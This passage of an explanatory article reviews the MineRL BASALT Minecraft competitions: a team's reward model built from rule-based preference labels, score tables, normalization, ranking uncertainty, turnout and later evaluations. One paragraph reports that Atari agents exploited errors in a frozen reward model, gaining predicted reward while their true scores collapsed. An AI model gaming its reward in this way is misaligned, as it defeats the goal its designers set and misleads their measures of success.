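P(clip 1 preferred) = exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If they are 3 and 2, the model gives the first clip a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Training reduces −log P for the clip the judge preferred, which moves the predictions towards the labels. Only the difference between the totals affects this probability, so the model learns how clips compare, and its rewards have no fixed zero point.

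### Labels without judges

The team ran short of time and had a program label the clips instead of people. The program followed three rules:

- A clip from a human demonstration always beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent always beats a clip of random actions.
- A clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

The contest's ten-hour limit on online feedback would probably have allowed enough time for human judges. Ibarz and colleagues used as few as 1,133 labels per game and estimated that a judge could provide 750 an hour. At that rate, labeling would take about an hour and a half per task, or six hours for all four. Nobody knows whether so few labels would have been enough in Minecraft.

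Ibarz and colleagues had also used automatic labels, but only to supplement ordinary ones. Their largest setup began with 500 ordinary labels and 1,000 automatic ones that marked demonstrations as better than the agent's play, then added 6,300 more ordinary labels during training. In most of their experiments, a program assigned the ordinary labels from the game's true score, so they contained information about the goal. NotYourRL's rules did not depend on whether a clip contained a waterfall, a pen or a cave, so they would have been the same for any task.

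The labels also don't reflect the agent's progress. A clip of the agent making a fine waterfall is still ranked below one of a person walking across the hills. A reward model trained this way is close to GAIL's classifier, which rewards the agent for looking human, and Ibarz and colleagues note the same similarity for their automatic labels. NotYourRL had set out to add people's judgments to imitation, but without those judgments its method was another form of imitation.

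### Accurate predictions and no better behavior

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training the agent on the model's rewards produced no visible improvement. The team instead submitted the Q-network from the imitation stage.

According to Shah and colleagues, the team's tentative explanation is that the good and bad clips were easy enough to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. This is plausible. Suppose the view moves steadily forward in 90 percent of the human clips but only 20 percent of the agent's, because the agent often spins or gets stuck. A model that rewards steady movement, and guesses when both clips or neither show it, picks the human clip 85 percent of the time: 72 percent from pairs in which only the human clip shows the movement, plus half of the 26 percent that are ties. An agent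 trained on that reward would learn to walk steadily but would get no reward for pouring water.

Short clips make this worse. Ibarz and colleagues used clips of about 1.7 seconds, or 34 Minecraft time steps. If NotYourRL's were similar, and a person pours water during three of the 3,600 time steps in a recording, then at most 3 percent of the human clips show any pouring. The program also marks the rest as good behavior, and a network can predict those labels very well from how people move and look around.

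The 80 percent figure may also hide large differences in accuracy between the rules. If each rule supplied a third of the pairs, a model could get 95 percent right on the pairs with human or random clips, do no better than chance on the early-or-late pairs, and still average 80 percent. Only the early-or-late pairs had anything to do with progress through a task, and even there the assumption that later clips are better is unreliable, because the last minute of a failed attempt is no better than the first.

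The labels may not have been the only problem. Ibarz and colleagues trained for 50 million steps per game, while NotYourRL had four days of computing for all four tasks. Ibarz and colleagues also found that deep Q-learning from demonstrations was extremely sensitive to small visual differences between the recordings and the agent's own view. When they blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, the agent's results fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The rendering differences that AIcrowd had warned about could cause similar trouble in Minecraft, although nobody has reported that they affected NotYourRL.

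NotYourRL thought real human feedback would most likely have made the reward model more useful, but did not test this. The Atari results give only partial support. Human judges did about as well as the score-reading program in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because they rewarded actions they thought would help, such as hitting the ball, instead of points scored. Unlike fixed rules, though, judges could respond with new labels when an agent found a way to collect predicted reward without playing well, marking that behavior as bad. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model, agents in three games learned to exploit its errors, and their true scores collapsed.

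*DIP-RL*, a later method, inferred preferences from demonstrations and used them to train a reward model for chopping trees in Minecraft. Its agent performed competitively with the alternatives on that task, which is much narrower than building a house that suits its village.

The agent NotYourRL submitted was therefore fairly similar to the organizers' behavioral cloning baseline, but scored well above it. The team had simplified the agent's choices by reducing camera movement to a few fixed options, ignoring very small camera movements in the recordings, and dropping sneaking, sprinting and contradictory combinations such as walking forward and backward at once. The agent could also choose only one action from each group, such as one item or one camera movement. Fewer choices mean more examples of each, which helps when there are at most 80 recordings per task. The expert classification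 loss may have helped too, but the team published no comparison that separates the two effects.

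## Scores, turnout and the reliability of the ranking

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and paid contractors compared them with one another and with the organizers' baseline. Shah and colleagues published the normalized scores below. Zero is the average of the 11 entries on each task. The last column was recalculated from their figures and was not used in the official ranking.

| Team | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse | Average | Average without MakeWaterfall |
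|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.60 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| UEF | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
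| Baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| chrischongtt | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Granite | 0.10 | −0.61 | −1.12 | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| PA-P | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 | −0.49 | −0.40 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, it would have placed fourth, 0.09 points above the baseline. It would still have placed first if any one of the other three tasks had been left out.

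Obsidian did best at finding caves and NotYourRL at penning animals. The organizers were pleased that each of the top three did well on a different task, since this suggests the tasks test different abilities. It also means the final order depends heavily on how much each task counts.

KAIROS also won the prize for the most human-like agent, which raters chose by comparing videos, as for the main ranking. The organizing committee gave NotYourRL the prize for creative research, although the team had left its reward model out of the agent it submitted. AIcrowd lists three winners of the community support prize: Alexander Nikulin, Tom Lieberum of NotYourRL and a user called marthinwurer. The five lottery prizes for people who had compared agents on the website went to Chan Jun Shern of NotYourRL, Edmund Mills of obsidian, Hai Dang, Mina and a user called twinkleshine_ponyrumpus.

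### How the normalization affected the result

The organizers turned each agent's TrueSkill rating x on a task into a normalized score with this formula:

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the mean of all the entries' ratings on that task, and σ is their standard deviation. (TrueSkill uses the same two letters for a single agent's skill and uncertainty.) Dividing by σ alone would give every task the same spread, so that a task with widely spread ratings couldn't dominate the average. But if all the agents behave about equally well on a task, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones, so the organizers never divided by less than 1.

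BuildVillageHouse was the kind of task they had in mind. Its scores range only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing the scores by that standard deviation would have multiplied every difference by about 11 and raised mina's 0.18 to about 2.0, even though raters could hardly tell mina's house from anyone else's.

The standard deviation was also below 1 on FindCave (0.55) and CreateVillageAnimalPen (0.75), so the normalized scores on these three tasks are ordinary TrueSkill points measured from the average. The MakeWaterfall scores have a standard deviation of 1.00, which suggests that the ratings were spread widely enough for the division to apply.

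Setting the minimum at 1 decided who won. With no minimum, the published scores would give obsidian an average of 1.28, NotYourRL 0.85, mina 0.65 and KAIROS 0.48. A minimum of 0.7, the typical uncertainty of a single rating, would also have limited the house scores, but obsidian would have won with 0.82, ahead of NotYourRL with 0.73 and KAIROS with 0.65. The organizers had a good reason for setting a minimum, but it isn't a reason to choose 1 over 0.7.

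### How certain the order is

Shah and colleagues saw a large gap between the top three teams and the rest, but only a small one among the top three. They thought it plausible that a second evaluation would rank those three differently.

The top three averages are 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while a rating on a single task is typically uncertain by 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the average of four ratings is uncertain by about 0.35 and the difference between two teams' averages by about 0.5. KAIROS's lead of 0.06 over obsidian is an eighth of that, which gives KAIROS roughly a 55 percent chance of really being the better entry. An extra quarter of a point on any one task would have put obsidian first.

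The gap between NotYourRL and mina is less certain than "large" implies. NotYourRL led by 0.50 points, which is about the same size as the uncertainty in the gap, so by the same calculation there is roughly a one-in-six chance that mina's entry was actually better.

These odds are rough and may overstate the role of luck. If chance alone moved each rating by 0.7, even 11 identical agents would get ratings about that far apart, but the house ratings differ by much less. KAIROS's win on MakeWaterfall is much more certain than its overall win, because it beat the next team there by 2.6 points, more than two and a half times the uncertainty of the difference.

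*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), a retrospective on the 2022 competition, puts the 2021 draw rate at 80 percent, which helps explain why the scores were so close. It cites the 2021 retrospective for this figure, but the figure doesn't appear there. Several people organized both competitions, so they probably had the original data.

Only one comparison in five picked a winner. The rest were draws, which are still evidence that the two agents were about equally good. The judging pool was also small. The 2021 retrospective lists eight people who provided the comparisons that determined the winners.

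The draws are not broken down by task, but BuildVillageHouse probably had the most, since its scores were nearly equal and nobody made much progress on it. Even on FindCave, which was meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do, though they clearly beat the baseline. Raters must often have watched two videos in which neither agent completed the task.

### Who took part

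The two retrospectives give different turnout figures. Shah and colleagues report about 300 registered participants, while Milani and colleagues report 358 individuals in 37 teams. Neither retrospective explains the difference, but both report 271 submissions.

The number of serious entries was much smaller. The organizers had planned to check the code of the ten best teams, and only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. About five teams used their own methods instead of building on the baseline. None of the top teams used online human feedback, although the contest was meant to encourage learning from people.

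Milani and colleagues also state that ten teams scored higher than the baseline in 2021, but the 2021 leaderboard shows seven. For 2022 they give 11 teams, but only eight are above the baseline in their own table. Both figures match the total number of teams on that year's published leaderboard, so they may have counted every listed team.

The organizers compared BASALT's turnout with that of MineRL Diamond, a sister contest in which agents had to obtain a diamond and a fixed reward function measured their progress. Diamond had around 450 registered participants and 1,190 submissions. That is one and a half times as many registered participants as BASALT, by the organizers' count, but more than four times as many submissions. Many of those who signed up for BASALT submitted little or nothing.

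The actual difference may be even larger, because AIcrowd's instructions had teams name one of the four tasks each time they submitted an agent. If the total of 271 counts each of these as a separate submission, it includes at most 67 complete sets of four, one for each task.

Publicity was probably not the main obstacle, since the organizers had advertised on Twitter, Hacker News and the Berkeley AI research blog, and VentureBeat and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had covered the contest. They suspected four other causes:

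- The submission system was hard to use, particularly with four tasks, and some people found the contest's web page confusing.
- Without a reward function, teams could not easily tell whether a change had improved their agent.
- The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and its order turned out to be completely different from the final one.
- Even FindCave was difficult, which made it hard to test ideas quickly.

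The second and third causes would have made each other worse. A team with no score of its own had to rely on the public ranking, which was misleading. This is a plausible reason why people gave up, but the organizers didn't survey those who dropped out.

The organizers recommended allowing at least three months for evaluation in later rounds, because in 2021 they finished it only about a week before the NeurIPS workshop. They also advised making the public leaderboard accurate or removing it, and helping newcomers with more baselines, better tutorials and easier installation.

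### The 2022 round

The organizers kept the four tasks for 2022 but gave teams a much better starting point. OpenAI had trained a model called VPT (Video PreTraining) to play Minecraft from more than 70,000 hours of internet video. The model could already walk around and explore, and teams could adapt it to the tasks using over 600 hours of new demonstrations. The 2021 teams had far fewer demonstrations and no such model.

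In a new introductory track, agents had to make a diamond shovel. The task had an ordinary reward function, so newcomers could learn the software while working towards a clear score. Participation rose to 446 people in 63 teams, with 504 submissions. Milani and colleagues attributed part of the increase to this track and thought that most of the additional teams were less experienced, because the number of teams that beat the baseline had hardly changed. The corrected counts of teams that beat it, seven and eight, fit that view, although the 2022 baseline was built on VPT and was presumably harder to beat.

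Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk replaced the small group of contractors. The workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each choice in writing. The organizers threw out 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049 from 65 workers.

In 2022, the draw rate fell to between 28 percent on FindCave and 44 percent on CreateVillageAnimalPen. Milani and colleagues caution that the change of judges may account for the difference. The 2022 matches also added two expert human players and a random agent, and it is easier to choose a winner when one of them is in the video. The lower rate therefore doesn't prove that the teams' agents had become easier to tell apart.

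These are the 2022 scores for the top two teams, KAIROS and the players included for comparison:

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Baseline | KAIROS | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −0.35 | −1.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.32 | −1.29 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.41 | −1.14 |
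| BuildVillageHouse | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −0.36 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −1.35 |

The winner, GoUp, again combined learned parts with hand-written scripts. It used an adapted VPT model to move around, trained image recognizers to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops, and scripted the construction of pillars, walls and doors. Its win was more convincing than KAIROS's in 2021 because it would still have come first if either MakeWaterfall or BuildVillageHouse were excluded.

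KAIROS returned with a very different agent. The team dropped its state machine and extended IQ-Learn, the imitation method that obsidian had used in 2021, by having people compare pairs of videos during training. This was much closer to what the organizers had hoped for, and one of their advisers gave it a research prize, but the agent finished just below the baseline. Milani and colleagues used it as an example of a contest's scoring conflicting with its purpose, and recommended giving future teams a more diverse set of baselines to build on.

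Both human players in the 2022 competition finished far above every agent. The weaker one scored 1.44 points more than GoUp, a gap more than twice GoUp's lead over UniTeam. The 2021 leaderboard includes no human players, and scores from different years are not comparable because each score depends on who else took part. The 2022 results therefore can't show how far the 2021 agents were from human level.

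### Later tests of the four tasks

After the second round, the organizers released the demonstrations and judgments as *BEDD*, which contains 361 hours of people doing the tasks and all 3,049 comparisons from 2022, covering 17 players. Judges had also answered more specific questions, such as which player chose the better location, and their answers reveal differences that a single success rate can hide. GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but judges rated it well below them for its choice of location and the quality of its picture.

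The release included rules for testing new agents. An agent may use only the image on the screen, nobody may modify the game, and people must make the final judgments. Later researchers have mostly used cheaper scoring methods. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, tested UniTeam's method, which finds a similar moment in a recording and copies what the person did next. The human ratings they report come from the 2022 contest. Their new tests covered only FindCave. They trained a network to recognize caves and counted an attempt as successful if the agent spent more than five seconds in one. Their agent succeeded 43 percent of the time, against 24 to 33 percent for adapted VPT models.

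Ryu, Chen and colleagues published the newest results on all four tasks in October 2026, in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their agent, Mirror, uses a large video model, adapted to each task with recordings of people playing, to generate a short video of what should happen next. A second network predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. It learns this by practicing in the game, without data on which keys the people pressed. For the BASALT tasks, the practice took five hours of game time.

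They tested Mirror in the 11 game worlds from the 2022 contest and took the other players' attempts from the published recordings:

| Task | Mirror | UniTeam | GoUp | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror's 36 percent on MakeWaterfall is progress for an agent without scripts, since every other learned agent in the comparison, including four recent models that follow written instructions, scored zero. On FindCave, Mirror succeeded in nine of 11 worlds (82 percent) and UniTeam in seven (64 percent), so Mirror's lead could be luck. The paper's abstract also claims that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks, but it beat GoUp only on FindCave. The two tied on waterfalls, and GoUp's four-year-old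 scripts did far better on houses.

Ryu and colleagues counted a waterfall as a success if the agent poured the water and the waterfall was in view at the end. No one judged how good the results looked, so the success rates can miss large differences in quality. For houses, GoUp's 91 percent is close to the human players' 100 percent, yet the judges in 2022 rated the human players' houses more than a point higher than GoUp's. The 2022 contest seems to be the latest in which people ranked agents on all four tasks.
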